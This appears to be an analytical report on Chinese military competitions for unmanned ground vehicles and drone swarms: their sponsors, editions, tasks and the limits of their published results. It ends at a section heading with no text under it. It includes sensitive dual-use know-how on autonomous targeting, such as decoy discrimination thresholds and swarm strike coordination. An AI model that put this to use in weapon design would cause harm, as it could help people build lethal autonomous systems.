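# Chinese Military Competitions for Ground Robots and Drone Swarms

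## Why the Chinese military holds robot competitions

Since the mid-2010s the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China, has held open competitions for military robots. Universities, state arms firms, private companies and military institutes send teams to a test ground to attempt tasks such as crossing rough country or searching for a target. The main series on land is Crossing Obstacles (跨越险阻), which the ground force has run since 2016 for unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), land vehicles or walking robots with nobody aboard. Unmanned Vanguard (无人争锋), which began in 2018, is for drone swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide a task among themselves.

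Most of what outsiders know about these contests comes from the organisers and Chinese state media. These sources are fairly good on who sponsored an event and what the sponsor hoped to gain. They are much weaker on how the machines performed, and the organisers have little reason to publicise failures.

### Who commissions military technology

The Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA. Until the end of 2015, it worked through four general departments, one of which, the General Armaments Department, oversaw weapons development. The four departments collectively ran the ground force ("the Army" below), which had no headquarters of its own, as Saunders and Wuthnow explained in *China's Goldwater-Nichols* (2016). The General Armaments Department therefore staged the 2014 unmanned-platform competition that was the forerunner of Crossing Obstacles. In *The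 PLA's AI Competitions* (The Diplomat, 2020), Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, traced the Army series back to that event.

On 31 December 2015 Xi announced a national headquarters for the Army, and on 11 January 2016 he replaced the four general departments with 15 organs directly under the CMC. *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (Cheung, 2019) describes what happened to the armaments department. Most of it became the CMC's Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons programmes across the PLA. Its ground-weapons units moved to the new Army headquarters. Its science and technology committee rose in rank and became the CMC Science and Technology Commission ("the Commission"), which reports directly to the CMC. The Commission's duties, according to Wikiwand's *Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission*, are to administer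 defence science strategy, lead work on frontier technology and bring civilian science into military use.

The government's 2019 defence white paper, *新时代的中国国防(双语全文)* (Xinhua, 2019), sets out the new division of labour, in which the CMC leads, regional theatre commands run operations, and the services build up forces and capabilities. The services matter most for the robot contests. The Army Equipment Department sponsored the first Crossing Obstacles in the year the new structure took effect, and it draws up the tasks through the Army's research academy. The Air Force's research academy manages Unmanned Vanguard with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence electronics group. The Commission has also sponsored contests, including a September 2018 counter-drone challenge mentioned in *2018年无人机领域热点评述* (Duan, Shen and colleagues, 2019), a review of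 that year's drone research.

The 2014 event came before the reorganisation, but the reorganisation seems to have given more military bodies a reason to hold contests. Clay's 2020 article in The Diplomat listed separate series under the Army, the Air Force, the Rocket Force (which operates China's land-based missiles) and the Strategic Support Force (then responsible for space and information operations), with the Navy about to start its own.

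### How a challenge differs from a contract

The Chinese military usually had little choice of supplier when it bought weapons. According to Cheung, a few state-owned corporations dominated each of the six sectors of the defence industry in the mid-2010s, and the PLA typically awarded a contract to one of them without competition. It used competitive bidding only for things like logistics supplies. Even a contract for a complex weapon could be one or two pages long and leave quality, price and schedule vague.

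The PLA's pricing made this worse by paying contractors their actual costs plus a 5 percent profit. A vehicle that cost 10 million yuan to build would earn its maker 500,000 yuan. If the maker's engineers found a way to build it for 6 million, the profit would drop to 300,000. Contractors therefore had no financial reason to look for a cheaper design, and little reason to risk their own money on an untried one.

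A challenge lets the sponsor see machines perform before committing to buy anything. The sponsor publishes a task rather than a specification for a particular machine, and anyone eligible can attempt it. Teams bring machines they have already built and run them over the same course, and their performance that day decides the ranking. At the first Crossing Obstacles, for example, there were 73 teams in a preliminary round and 22 in the final, grouped by type, weight and function so that similar machines competed against each other, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016* (2016), a repost of a Chinese military news report.

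Entrants tend to bring their own machines, but in software contests the host often supplies the setting. Entrants to the PLA's 2020 joint-operations challenge, a simulated attack on an island, had to train their decision-making programs on a simulation platform that the organisers built.

A good run over a course also doesn't show whether the team can manufacture a hundred of the machines or repair them in the field. The sponsor still has to find that out through contracts, which far outnumber the competitions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of public requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Requests on that scale suggest that the military now has other ways to reach new suppliers, so the competitions may not be the only reason a new one appears.

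### The American precedent

Duan and colleagues, most of them engineers at Chinese universities that work on drones, wrote that China had borrowed a research and development model from the leading military powers by holding drone contests. They did not name a foreign contest. The most likely model is the series of Grand Challenges that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2004. That link is an inference, but two things support it. Their review describes several DARPA drone programmes in detail, so they were following the agency closely. The Diplomat (2017) also reported that China had set up a military research agency on DARPA's pattern, to work alongside the Commission.

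DARPA's first Grand Challenge was a race for self-driving vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, with a $1 million prize. None finished, and the best covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in 2005. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to a mock town, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules and drive among other cars.

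The races showed publicly, in a way contractors' reports could not, how much progress had been made over 18 months. They also trained members of university teams who went on to lead commercial self-driving projects. That is why the journalist Alex Davies, in a Wired history cited in Leslie's *Robots Tackle DARPA Underground Challenge* (2022), called the 2004 event the race that "launched the self-driving car". DARPA kept using the format, including in its later Subterranean Challenge, where it tested for about two and a half years whether robots could move, perceive and communicate underground (Host, *DARPA holds Subterranean Challenge robotics prize competition*).

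The American Grand Challenge required vehicles to drive themselves and did not allow teams to steer them by radio. A Chinese contest that adopts the same format, with a shared course and a ranking, does not necessarily have the same requirement.

### What the organisers want

The sponsors have been fairly open about their aims. An officer in the General Armaments Department said the 2014 competition was meant to check whether autonomous vehicles could cope with a battlefield and to "test out new avenues for military innovation" (Clay's translation). After the 2016 challenge, the Army promised to mobilise "all sectors of the society" for research on its equipment.

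More recent notices are similar. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University collected and machine-translated a set of them from 2023 and 2024. In one, the organisers of an unmanned-systems contest wanted to find and cultivate new technology and turn civilian inventions into "combat effectiveness". The 2023 edition of Crossing Obstacles included a competition for new concepts as well as trials of complete systems and algorithms, because the sponsor also wanted ideas about how to use robots in war. Some organisers named a weakness they hoped to fix. In the notice for a contest in stopping enemy swarms, the organisers wrote that existing defences had little autonomy and reacted slowly.

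These statements of purpose come from invitations, in which a sponsor will naturally make the purpose sound important. The complaints are probably more informative, because an organiser gains little by inventing shortcomings in its own side's equipment.

The military's wish for civilian entrants reflects a national policy, military-civil fusion, which draws civilian firms and universities into defence work and passes defence technology to the civilian sector. *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms* traces the motive to the 1991 Gulf War, after which Chinese strategists agreed that technology decided modern conflicts. Earlier governments had promoted the same idea under another name since the early 2000s, but Cheung judged that they had achieved little. Weak coordination, poor protection of intellectual property and a lack of common technical standards hindered the effort. Xi made fusion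 a national priority in 2015 and became chair of a new body to direct it in January 2017. That year the Commission and the science ministry issued a joint plan for research in fields including artificial intelligence and advanced electronics.

The Chinese military has its own arms industry but opens its robot competitions to outsiders for two reasons. One is the closed market that Cheung described, in which established suppliers had few rivals and little reward for taking risks. The other is specific to robots. Small drones, cameras, laser scanners and image-recognition software all have large civilian markets, and many of the engineers who know them best have never worked for an arms company. Duan and colleagues noted that many drone companies had taken up swarm technology, mostly for commercial displays. A contest lets such a firm show what it can do without first winning a place in the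 procurement system.

Private firms made up 26 of the 61 lead institutions at Crossing Obstacles in 2018, more than the military colleges, state-owned companies or research institutes, according to defence ministry figures in Asymmetric Dialogue's *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018). These figures only show who entered. The military's usual suppliers also took part, including China North Industries Group, the state-owned maker of tanks and artillery, which had a team in the 2016 contest.

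### How many contests there are

CSET's survey is the broadest attempt so far to count these events. Its researchers searched a dataset of PLA notices published between January 2023 and December 2024, using Chinese keywords such as "challenge", "competition" and "wargame". The word "challenge" alone returned about 90 related documents, from which they identified 14 main challenges. Ten of these spanned at least two domains (land, sea, air, cyberspace and so on). The researchers also listed 18 national contests from Chinese news reports, over half of them about drones or defences against drones.

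CSET treats the 10 multi-domain competitions as evidence that the PLA is acting on its talk of joint operations, in which the services fight as one force. Only four of them cover more than one physical domain, such as land and air. The other six qualify because CSET counts cyberspace or information as a domain, and one of those is an Air Force contest in which programs fight simulated one-on-one air battles, with no other service involved. The list is still a sign of interest in combining different kinds of unmanned machine, but it is weaker evidence of joint operations than the total suggests.

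The total of 14 should also be read with caution. One entry is a notice seeking a supplier to build a platform for an artificial-intelligence contest, rather than a contest itself, and two others are successive editions of the same Navy series. CSET gives no rule for choosing the 14 from the 90 documents. It acknowledges that the survey uses only public sources, covers a small fraction of the PLA's procurement notices for the period, and leaves out wargames. The survey indicates what the PLA was willing to advertise in those two years, but it cannot show whether contests are becoming more common because there is no earlier count for comparison.

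### Remote control, programmed routes and autonomy

Reports of the contests use "unmanned", "intelligent" and "autonomous" loosely, but the meaning of a result depends on which term applies. Suppose the task is to take a supply vehicle down a forest track blocked by a fallen tree.

If a tree blocks a remote-controlled vehicle, a person watching the vehicle's camera sees the tree and steers around it. A vehicle on a pre-programmed route follows a stored path, so it stops at the tree or hits it. Lin and Lin's *淺析中共地面無人戰鬥車發展對我防衛作戰之啟示*, a Taiwanese military study of PLA ground vehicles, describes a simple use of such routes, in which an operator sets a patrol route around a base and the vehicle follows it. An autonomous vehicle detects the tree with its own sensors, works out a way past it and carries on without anyone steering.

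All three vehicles are unmanned. The first and third might finish in the same time, so finishing time alone cannot distinguish a capable autonomous vehicle from a skilled remote driver. In many real systems, the vehicle drives itself until it gets stuck, and then a person takes over. Judging those systems would also require knowing how often the person stepped in.

The number of drones can also be misleading. Duan and colleagues described a 2018 light show in Nanjing in which a computer program controlled 400 drones to form pictures in the night sky. If each drone only flew to its assigned points, the drones were following 400 pre-programmed routes, not dividing a task among themselves.

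A national contest for young people has "intelligent unmanned systems" in its name, but a team could win one of its events with no autonomy on board. A political office in the CMC's mobilisation department is among the contest's official guides. In the event, described in the 2025 programme from the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics (2025), contestants steer a small aircraft into targets through an optical fibre, which carries the control signal where radio jamming cannot reach it. The organisers score hits and time, and do not prescribe equipment. The following year's rules, *全国青少年智能无人系统应用大赛赛项规则* (2026), require a team of five to bring five aircraft, each with its own camera, fibre and control station with a display, and each team member attacks one of five targets. The event tests piloting and low-cost, jam-resistant design.

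## The Crossing Obstacles challenge for ground vehicles

The 2014 forerunner of Crossing Obstacles drew 21 unmanned vehicles from more than ten research institutes. Teams from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main engineering university, finished first and second. The Beijing Institute of Technology, a civilian university that does a lot of weapons research, came third, and the PLA's Military Transportation University came fourth. *China's Industrial and Military Robotics Development*, a 2016 DGI study for a US congressional commission, reports these results.

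According to DGI, the department's five-year plan and two national science programmes were already funding research on guidance for ground vehicles. Some of the 2014 teams may therefore have been demonstrating state-funded technology.

### The editions so far

In 2023 the organisers announced what they called the fifth Crossing Obstacles, in a notice that CSET collected. Only four earlier contests are on record: those of 2014, 2016 and 2018, and one that the Army postponed from 2020 to 2021, as The Diplomat reported. The 2023 contest is the fifth if the organisers counted all four. That is some evidence that the 2021 contest took place, but organisers can also keep a number for an event they cancel, and no account of the 2021 contest has been found.

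| Year | Dates and place | Sponsor | Entrants | Groups | Known winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Unknown | General Armaments Department | 21 vehicles | Unknown | NUDT (first and second) |
| 2016 | Preliminary: Tahe, Heilongjiang, 6–13 September. Final: ended in Beijing, 18 October | Army Equipment Department | 73 teams from 44 organisations; 22 finalists | 5 | Military Transportation University, Sunward; other champions unknown |
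| 2018 | Changping, Beijing, 12–23 September | Army Equipment Department | 136 teams, 61 lead organisations | 10, in 4 categories | Unknown |
| 2021 | Postponed from 2020 | Army Equipment Department | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2023 | Unknown | An Army unit | Unknown | 3 contests | Unknown |

Online searches found no results from 2023 and no notice of an edition in 2025 or 2026, though the Army may still have held one. The contest is hard to search for because its Chinese name is a stock phrase. For example, *陆上无人装备亮相阅兵场* (Fan and Liang, 2025), a Global Times report on the ground robots in the September 2025 Beijing parade, opens with the same four characters without referring to the contest.

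### The machines of 2016

The 2016 edition is the best documented. Its purpose was to look for robotic technology that might suit the PLA, according to Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs* (2016), which summarised the military's own newspaper. The organisers' call for entrants, which DGI cites, listed five competitions:

- reconnaissance over rough ground
- marching in formation over rough ground
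- reconnaissance and search in a town
- mountain transport by "bionic" machines, meaning ones that walk like animals
- mountain transport by other machines

The finalists also fell into five groups, A to E. Popular Science's *China's army hosts an autonomous robot contest* describes them, and a blog reposted the article as *An Autonomous Robot Contest*.

Group A was for highly autonomous cars. Most of the known finalists were converted civilian SUVs, such as the Beijing Institute of Technology's Teli, which had the body of a Toyota Land Cruiser. The group also included SMART 1, a tracked vehicle from the military's transport institute, apparently built on the chassis of an airborne fighting vehicle. Group B was for all-terrain vehicles, and its finalists included two four-wheel-drive machines based on military reconnaissance vehicles, one from NUDT and one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

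Group C had small tracked robots of the kind police and soldiers use for bomb disposal. Its five finalists included entries from civilian companies. Group D had three walking robots. Shandong University and China North Industries Group (Norinco) each entered a four-legged machine, and Beijing Jiaotong University entered one whose legs were linkages of rigid bars. In this type of leg, a turning crank produces the whole stepping motion, so the computer has fewer joints to control. Group E was for cargo carriers. Two of its finalists had six driven wheels, and Sunward, a construction machinery maker, joined two four-wheeled robots into a train.

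Groups C, D and E match the town search and the two mountain-transport competitions. Groups A and B presumably took the two rough-ground competitions, though no source confirms which group took which competition.

The official report reposted by Army Recognition named only two of the winning organisations and did not give their groups. If the transport institute is the Military Transportation University, its only known finalist was SMART 1, so it probably won group A. Sunward also had only one known finalist, so it probably won group E. The winner of group D had to beat only two other machines in the final.

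All three organisations that placed in the top four in 2014 reached the 2016 final. The Military Transportation University rose from fourth place to a championship, but this is weak evidence that its vehicles had improved, because the Army had split the field into groups and no longer ranked all the vehicles together.

### From crossing ground to fighting on it

The 2018 figures come from the Ministry of National Defence, through what looks like a trade-press article reposted on the blog Asymmetric Dialogue. The ministry's original statement has not been found. Besides the 26 private companies, the 61 lead organisations included 14 "military and political colleges", 11 research institutes and 10 state-owned companies. "Political" is probably a mistranslation of a word for civilian, since the list has no other category for civilian universities.

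The ministry said the contest would examine how vehicles crossed very difficult ground while carrying out a task. The teams competed at a test site of the Army research academy's armoured-forces institute, according to The Diplomat. The events covered autonomous movement, reconnaissance, walking robots, and joint operations in which aircraft and ground vehicles sealed off an area. The programme for mountain vehicles included reconnaissance, strikes and breaking through defences as well as transport. Neither account names a winner.

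The Army planned more ambitious categories for the postponed edition, including a swarm of air and ground machines that would find and strike targets, and animal-like robots that would fight beside soldiers. The published task lists for 2016 include nothing comparable. The change is good evidence of what the Army wanted by 2020, but it doesn't show that any team could build such systems.

The names of the three 2023 competitions (comprehensive scenario, concept innovation and intelligent algorithm) suggest that a team could enter the concept or algorithm competition without building a vehicle. CSET also found a notice for a separate contest, hosted by an Army unit, that involved detecting targets over a wide area, combining information into one picture and crossing complex ground. Its aims overlap with those of Crossing Obstacles, but it is unclear whether the two are connected.

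### One run, step by step

Yu Zhou's account in *Unmanned Ground Systems Challenge* is the most detailed by an entrant. Zhou and three teammates from the State Key Laboratory of Robotics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part in October 2016. The final ended that month and the Academy had a vehicle in group B, so that was probably the team's vehicle. Zhou worked on building the map and on finding the vehicle's position after it lost GPS. Zhou did not describe how the team handled the later steps, from planning onwards, so the description of them below follows standard practice for such vehicles.

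The vehicle first has to sense the ground. A laser scanner measures the distance to thousands of points by timing how long pulses of light take to return. The team used scanners with one, 32 and 64 beams. One beam measures a single slice of the scene, while 64 beams measure enough slices to show the shape of a bank or a tree trunk. Because each scanner sits at a different place on the vehicle, the same rock has different coordinates in each scan. The team calibrated the scanners by working out their relative positions and angles, so that software could combine all the points into one cloud. Zhou also filled in some points by hand but did not specify when. This would be harmless while preparing a system, but nobody could do it for a vehicle driving itself.

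Next, the software has to separate the road from everything standing on it. Zhou fitted a plane to the road using RANSAC (random sample consensus). The computer picks three points at random, enough to define a plane, and counts how many other points lie within a few centimetres of it. It repeats this many times and keeps the plane with the most points. A tree can't distort the result, because a plane through its points will match few others.

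The number of tries needed depends on how much of the scene is road. If a fraction *w* of the points lie on the road, three random picks all land on it with probability *w*³. To have probability *p* of at least one try with all three points on the road, the computer needs about log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *w*³) tries. If 60 percent of the points are road, 19 tries give a 99 percent chance. If only 20 percent are road, as might happen on an overgrown track, the same chance takes about 570 tries. Off-road, the bigger problem is that the ground may not be flat. If the computer fits a single plane to a rutted or curving slope, it will classify some good ground as an obstacle and may miss a shallow ditch.

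Zhou then turned the points into a grid map, which divides the ground into small squares and stores the vehicle's information about each one. The software extracted the road from an image of this map and thinned it to a centre line for the vehicle to follow.

The vehicle also has to know where it is. GPS can fail under trees or between buildings, and an enemy can jam it. Zhou tried two replacements "to meet the requirements", which suggests that the organisers demanded navigation without satellites. In the first, a camera tracks visual features from frame to frame while motion sensors measure acceleration and turning. In the second, the computer lines up each laser scan with the previous one to work out how far the vehicle has moved. Both methods estimate position by adding up many small movements, so their errors accumulate.

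Suppose, using figures that do not come from the contest, that the error in a vehicle's estimated position grows by 1 percent of the distance travelled. The estimate will be 5 metres out after 500 metres and 50 metres out after 5 kilometres. Errors in direction can be worse. A vehicle that misjudges its heading by a constant one degree will be about 87 metres off to the side after 5 kilometres. The software can correct the estimate if it recognises a place the vehicle has already passed, but this cannot happen on a one-way route.

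A vehicle can stay on the track even when its estimate of its own position is off by 50 metres, because it steers by a map of its immediate surroundings that its scanners keep updating. The error matters when the vehicle has to choose between two forest turnings 40 metres apart, or report the position of a target for someone else to hit.

Once the computer has a map and the vehicle's position, it typically scores each map square by how hard it is to cross, low for firm road and very high for a boulder, and searches for the route to the next waypoint with the lowest total score. A controller turns the route into steering, throttle and braking, and corrects for slipping wheels. When a new obstacle appears, the computer plans again. The vehicle must also complete its task, such as recognising a target or delivering a load, and it can fail at this even if it drives perfectly.

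### What each kind of task tests

Navigation is hardest in field missions, because the distances are long and there are few kerbs or lane markings to guide the software. Marching in formation is easier in one respect, because a vehicle can follow the one in front instead of finding its own route. A convoy of five may therefore contain only one vehicle that navigates for itself, or none if a soldier drives the leader. Popular Science reported a similar ability in the modular robots in group E, which could follow a designated person or vehicle.

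Distances in an urban search are short, so a robot whose position error is 1 percent of the distance travelled is only a metre out after 100 metres. The difficulty comes from stairs, rubble and doorways, and from walls that block radio. A remotely driven robot may stop when its operator loses the signal, so one that can map a building and carry on alone has an advantage. Town search could therefore separate autonomous robots from remote-controlled ones better than any other event, provided the organisers let the signal fail. The published accounts give no details on whether they do.

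Mountain transport mostly tests the machine's hardware. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2015) made the case for legs in *四足机器人发展现状与展望*, published the year before the contest. A wheel has to roll over everything in its path, but a leg needs only separate footholds and can step across a hole. Legs can also absorb uneven ground, keeping the body and its load steady. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that four-legged robots still moved far less well than animals, which they blamed on the state of theory, materials and actuators. Three of them worked at Shandong University, which had a finalist in group D.

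The organisers put legged and wheeled machines in separate groups, so the contest could not show which carried loads better. Wang, Hou and colleagues have since studied robots that combine legs and wheels, in *Wheeled-legged robots for multi-terrain locomotion in plateau environments*. Their team included researchers from Shandong University and Norinco's vehicle institute. Norinco had also entered group D, but there is no evidence that the contest brought the researchers together.

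### Why a finished course is weak evidence of autonomy

The published accounts of the 2014, 2016 and 2018 contests do not describe any vehicle failing, and they omit finishing times, scores and how often a person took over. In 2016, 51 of the 73 teams did not get past the preliminary round, but the accounts do not show whether they broke down, got lost or were slower than the rest. The Chinese record is therefore much less useful than that of the first American Grand Challenge, where the public knew that every vehicle had failed and how far the best one got.

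Between 2016 and 2018, the number of teams grew by 86 percent, from 73 to 136, while the number of organisations grew by 39 percent, from 44 to 61. The average organisation went from about 1.7 teams to 2.2, although the two counts of organisations may not be quite comparable, since the 2018 figure covers only lead organisations. The Army had also doubled the number of groups from five to ten, which gave each organisation more events to enter. More teams probably mean more interest in military ground robots and more engineers with experience of them, but the number of teams doesn't measure autonomy, since they could all have entered remote-controlled machines.

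A good chassis can make up for poor software, so a vehicle could win on a course full of high obstacles against one that drives itself far better. Sunward's eight-wheeled Dragon&Horse II, unveiled at a Chinese air show in 2018, can cross a 1.2-metre vertical obstacle, according to Army Recognition's *AirShow China 2018* (2018). That is impressive for a transport vehicle, but the ability comes from its wheels, suspension and engine, and it would climb just as well with a person steering it by radio.

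Researchers in China already had more detailed ways to score autonomy. *Task-specific performance evaluation of UGVs* (2014) assessed five vehicles from the 2012 Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, a civilian contest, on four abilities: perceiving the surroundings, driving on structured roads, driving in unstructured areas and replanning a route when conditions changed. One of its methods ranks vehicles by how close their scores are to the best possible set. Each vehicle's rating is *d*₂ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂), where *d*₁ is the distance from the best possible scores and *d*₂ is the distance from the worst, so a perfect vehicle gets 1. The separate scores are more useful than the final rating because they can show that a vehicle drives well on roads but cannot replan. The Army may keep scores like these for Crossing Obstacles, but it has not published them.

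In the World Robot Conference's *未知空间挑战赛*, a civilian contest in a mock-up of an abandoned factory, a robot gets no points for an obstacle if a person intervenes. This rule probably doesn't test autonomy. In the preliminary round, operators may watch the whole course while they control their robots, so "intervention" there probably means going in to free a stuck machine.

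## The drone-swarm challenges

The organisers of the first Unmanned Vanguard, in 2018, announced that nobody could intervene between take-off and landing. No such rule appears in the published accounts of Crossing Obstacles. If the judges enforced the rule, a good result at Unmanned Vanguard would be much better evidence of autonomy than completing the ground course at Crossing Obstacles.

### Who ran which contest

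The Air Force hosted that first contest in June 2018 in Laishui, a county in Hebei province, according to Duan and colleagues. An institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) organised it with other bodies, and The Diplomat reported that it took place at a CETC industrial park. CETC was itself a leading developer of drone swarms. Duan and colleagues report that the company flew 200 fixed-wing drones together in May 2018, beating the previous record of 119. There is no evidence that CETC entered the contest it helped to run.

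It is less clear whether the Commission ever sponsored a swarm contest. Searches for one called 无人机集群智能挑战赛, roughly "intelligent drone-swarm challenge", found nothing. Duan and colleagues do credit the Commission with one contest, 无形截击-2018 ("Invisible Interception"), the counter-drone challenge of September 2018. A research centre of Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft maker, was one of its co-organisers. Duan and colleagues wrote that the contest aimed to speed up counter-drone technology, but gave no tasks, entrants or results and did not mention whether the targets flew in swarms. The two contests took place three months apart and have similar Chinese names, so it would be easy to credit the Commission with both.

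Three editions of Unmanned Vanguard are on record. A month before the first, the Global Times (2018) reported in *中国无人机集群比赛"闯三关"* that dozens of teams had signed up. The Diplomat reported that the second took place in Xi'an but gave no date. Liu, an entrant, described the third on an undated web page, *The Third "Unmanned Vanguard" Intelligent Swarm System Challenge*. The third probably took place after November 2020, because The Diplomat's account from that month covers the series only up to the second. CSET also found the series, under the name "Uncrewed Supremacy", in Chinese news reports mainly from 2023 to 2025. Those reports could refer to the third edition or a later one.

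| Contest | Date and place | Host or organiser | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned Vanguard, first | June 2018, Laishui | Air Force, CETC institute | Dozens of teams registered |
| 无形截击-2018 | September 2018 | The Commission, AVIC research centre | Unknown |
| Unmanned Vanguard, second | By November 2020, Xi'an | Air Force research academy, CETC institute | Unknown |
| Unmanned Vanguard, third | Unknown | Unknown | Liu's team; others unknown |
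| Game of Huashan | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yuanrong Qihang | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

Searches found no winner for any of these contests. Figures from similar events cannot fill the gaps. The Air Force Engineering University opened a different series, Intelligent Aerospace, in Xi'an in December 2018, with about 100 teams and 800 people. Its flying events included air combat between pairs of drones, far fewer than a swarm would use. The swarm competition at Beihang University, covered in Lu's *9th International UAV Grand Prix* (2024), is also separate because learned societies and universities run it.

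### The three tasks of 2018

All public information about how the 2018 tasks worked comes from the Global Times report, which was published before anyone had flown. After the event, Duan and colleagues listed the skills the judges had assessed. These were much the same as those in the report, so the organisers probably kept the tasks as planned. Duan and colleagues did not report how any team performed.

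Throughout the challenges, the drones had to be fully autonomous and could not use satellite navigation. The newspaper explained that, unlike drones in a light show, they would have to recognise targets and avoid one another by themselves.

Losing satellite navigation is harder on a swarm than on a single vehicle. At the 1 percent drift assumed earlier for a ground vehicle, two neighbouring drones could each be 3 metres off after 300 metres. If they have drifted in opposite directions, their estimate of the gap between them is wrong by 6 metres, three times the actual gap in a formation with 2-metre spacing. The drones therefore need to measure the distance to each other directly, with cameras or some kind of ranging sensor, rather than just compare their estimated positions by radio.

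In the first task, drones raced in dense formation through four gates. The gates were placed at random along the route, so teams could not store the path in advance. The drones had to find each gate, coordinate an order or a tighter formation, pass through and spread out again.

In the second challenge, a formation searched a set area containing real targets and decoys. The drones had to find, identify and locate the targets, then hit the real ones. They lost points for hitting a decoy. The newspaper did not give the point values, but if hitting a real target earns *a* points and hitting a decoy loses *b*, an attack is worth making only when the chance that the target is real exceeds *b* / (*a* + *b*). That threshold is one half if the two values are equal, and two-thirds if the penalty is twice the reward.

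A swarm can distinguish real targets from decoys more reliably by having a second drone look. If half the objects are decoys and each look is right 80 percent of the time, an object that two independent looks both identify as real is real about 94 percent of the time. But drones with the same camera and software tend to make the same mistakes, so the second look would help less than that unless it came from a different angle.

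The third task, "autonomous recovery and aerial refuelling", required the drones to dock one after another with a lead drone in flight. However, both accounts describe the skill under test as precise positioning and "pre-docking", and neither mentions any transfer of fuel, so the drones may only have had to reach and hold the right position behind the leader. The newspaper presented the event in the context of American work, since DARPA had just announced its own recovery trials.

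These tasks were ambitious for their time. In January 2018 a team from NUDT flew about 20 drones that gathered in the air, went to a set area and completed a reconnaissance mission. Duan and colleagues wrote that the flight had tested several techniques, including control of many drones by very few human supervisors, but they did not mention flying without satellites. The CETC flight of 200 drones set a record for the number of drones.

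Some Chinese specialists later thought that the country's research had focused too much on numbers. In a 2021 article in a Chinese shipbuilding journal, they wrote that Chinese work had mainly aimed at large formations and their control, while American researchers had moved on to combat missions. Ditter (2025) cites the article in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a study for the US research organisation CNA. The Air Force was already asking for a combat mission in 2018 with its search-and-attack task, but that doesn't show that anyone could fly one under the announced rules.

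### How the scoring works against safety

In the gate race, a team scored more for finishing with more drones, keeping a denser formation and flying faster, each of which makes a collision more likely. The Global Times did not report a scoring formula.

Flying faster makes it harder to keep a dense formation. Before a drone reacts to a neighbour that brakes or swerves, it travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by its reaction time. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that distance is 1 metre at 5 metres per second and 2 metres at 10. A formation with gaps of 1.5 metres has 0.5 metres to spare at the lower speed and none at the higher one. A team can fly faster if it loosens the formation, but then it loses points for density.

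The risk of collision grows with the size of the team because every drone has to avoid every other one. Ten drones make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. The four gates add to the risk because the whole formation has to squeeze through a small opening at each one. If each drone has a 95 percent chance of getting through each gate, independently of the others, it has an 81 percent chance of passing all four. A team of ten can then expect about eight finishers, and the chance that all ten finish is about 13 percent.

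Whether a slower, safer flight scores higher depends on the formula. Suppose two hypothetical teams of ten fly equally dense formations. One flies at 5 metres per second with that 95 percent chance at each gate, while the other flies at 10 metres per second and its chance falls to 85 percent.

| | Slower team | Faster team |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finishers | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Score if points = finishers × speed | 41 | 52 |
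| Score if points = finishers² × speed | 332 | 272 |

Under the simpler formula, the faster team wins despite losing nearly half its drones, but the slower team wins if the judges give more weight to finishers. The choice of formula depends on how expendable the sponsor thinks the drones are. Wu Minwen, an NUDT professor whose work Ditter summarised, argued that a swarm of thousands could lose hundreds of drones without any effect on its fighting ability. A sponsor who agreed with Wu might be happy for the faster team to win. But for a university team with ten drones and a small budget, losing nearly half of them could end its season.

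The race's public criteria also include no separate penalty for collisions, though a drone that crashes presumably doesn't count as a finisher. Chinese researchers have suggested fuller measures. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens that others had used. Those for a formation gathering in the air included the time taken, the error in final position, the average time to deal with a fault, and the time lost to avoiding collisions. By recording all four, a judge could distinguish a lucky team from one whose drones coped well with problems.

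In the abstract of the same review, Zhao and colleagues complained that swarm testing suffered from unclear indicators, vague standards and backward methods. Their list of Chinese swarm trials from 2016 to 2020 includes the CETC and NUDT flights but none of the contests. They may have left the contests out on purpose, but the omission is also consistent with the lack of published results from Unmanned Vanguard, which would have left a reviewer with little to cite.

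### The third edition: scouts and attackers

By the third edition the organisers had moved away from large formations. According to Liu, each team sent three to five rotary-wing drones over the competition area to look for targets. Once they had a target's position, they sent attack instructions to fixed-wing drones waiting in the air, which dropped simulated munitions on it. Teams scored more for locating and hitting the target accurately and for finishing quickly.

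A rotary-wing drone suits scouting because it can hover and view an object from several sides, but it uses a lot of energy to stay up. A fixed-wing drone suits flying to the target because it flies faster and for longer on the same battery, but it cannot hover. The difficulty shifts from keeping formation to passing on information. An error in the scout's estimate of its own position also makes its estimate of the target's position wrong, which sends the fixed-wing drone to the wrong place however well it flies.

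If three scout drones need ten minutes to search the area, five could do it in six, provided no two cover the same ground. With so few aircraft, though, a team could get most of that time saving by giving each scout a fixed strip before take-off. The task needs real coordination only when something unexpected happens, for example when a scout fails and the others have to take over its strip, or when two report the same target and software has to recognise that there is only one.

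Liu's team built software for planning movement, making joint decisions and detecting objects. It demonstrated the system in simulation and then put the algorithm on real aircraft. Liu did not give a placing, a score or a time, so the description doesn't show how well the system performed in the competition. It also doesn't mention decoys, satellite navigation or a ban on human intervention. The organisers may have kept all three rules from 2018, but if they dropped the last one, an operator could have confirmed each target before the attack, and a win would not show that the aircraft could pick targets without human help.

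Some reports describe much larger Chinese swarms. In January 2026, for example, state television reported on a single operator controlling more than 200 drones, according to 3DTested. These larger numbers come from demonstrations, where the developer chooses the task and the conditions.

### Contests in stopping a swarm

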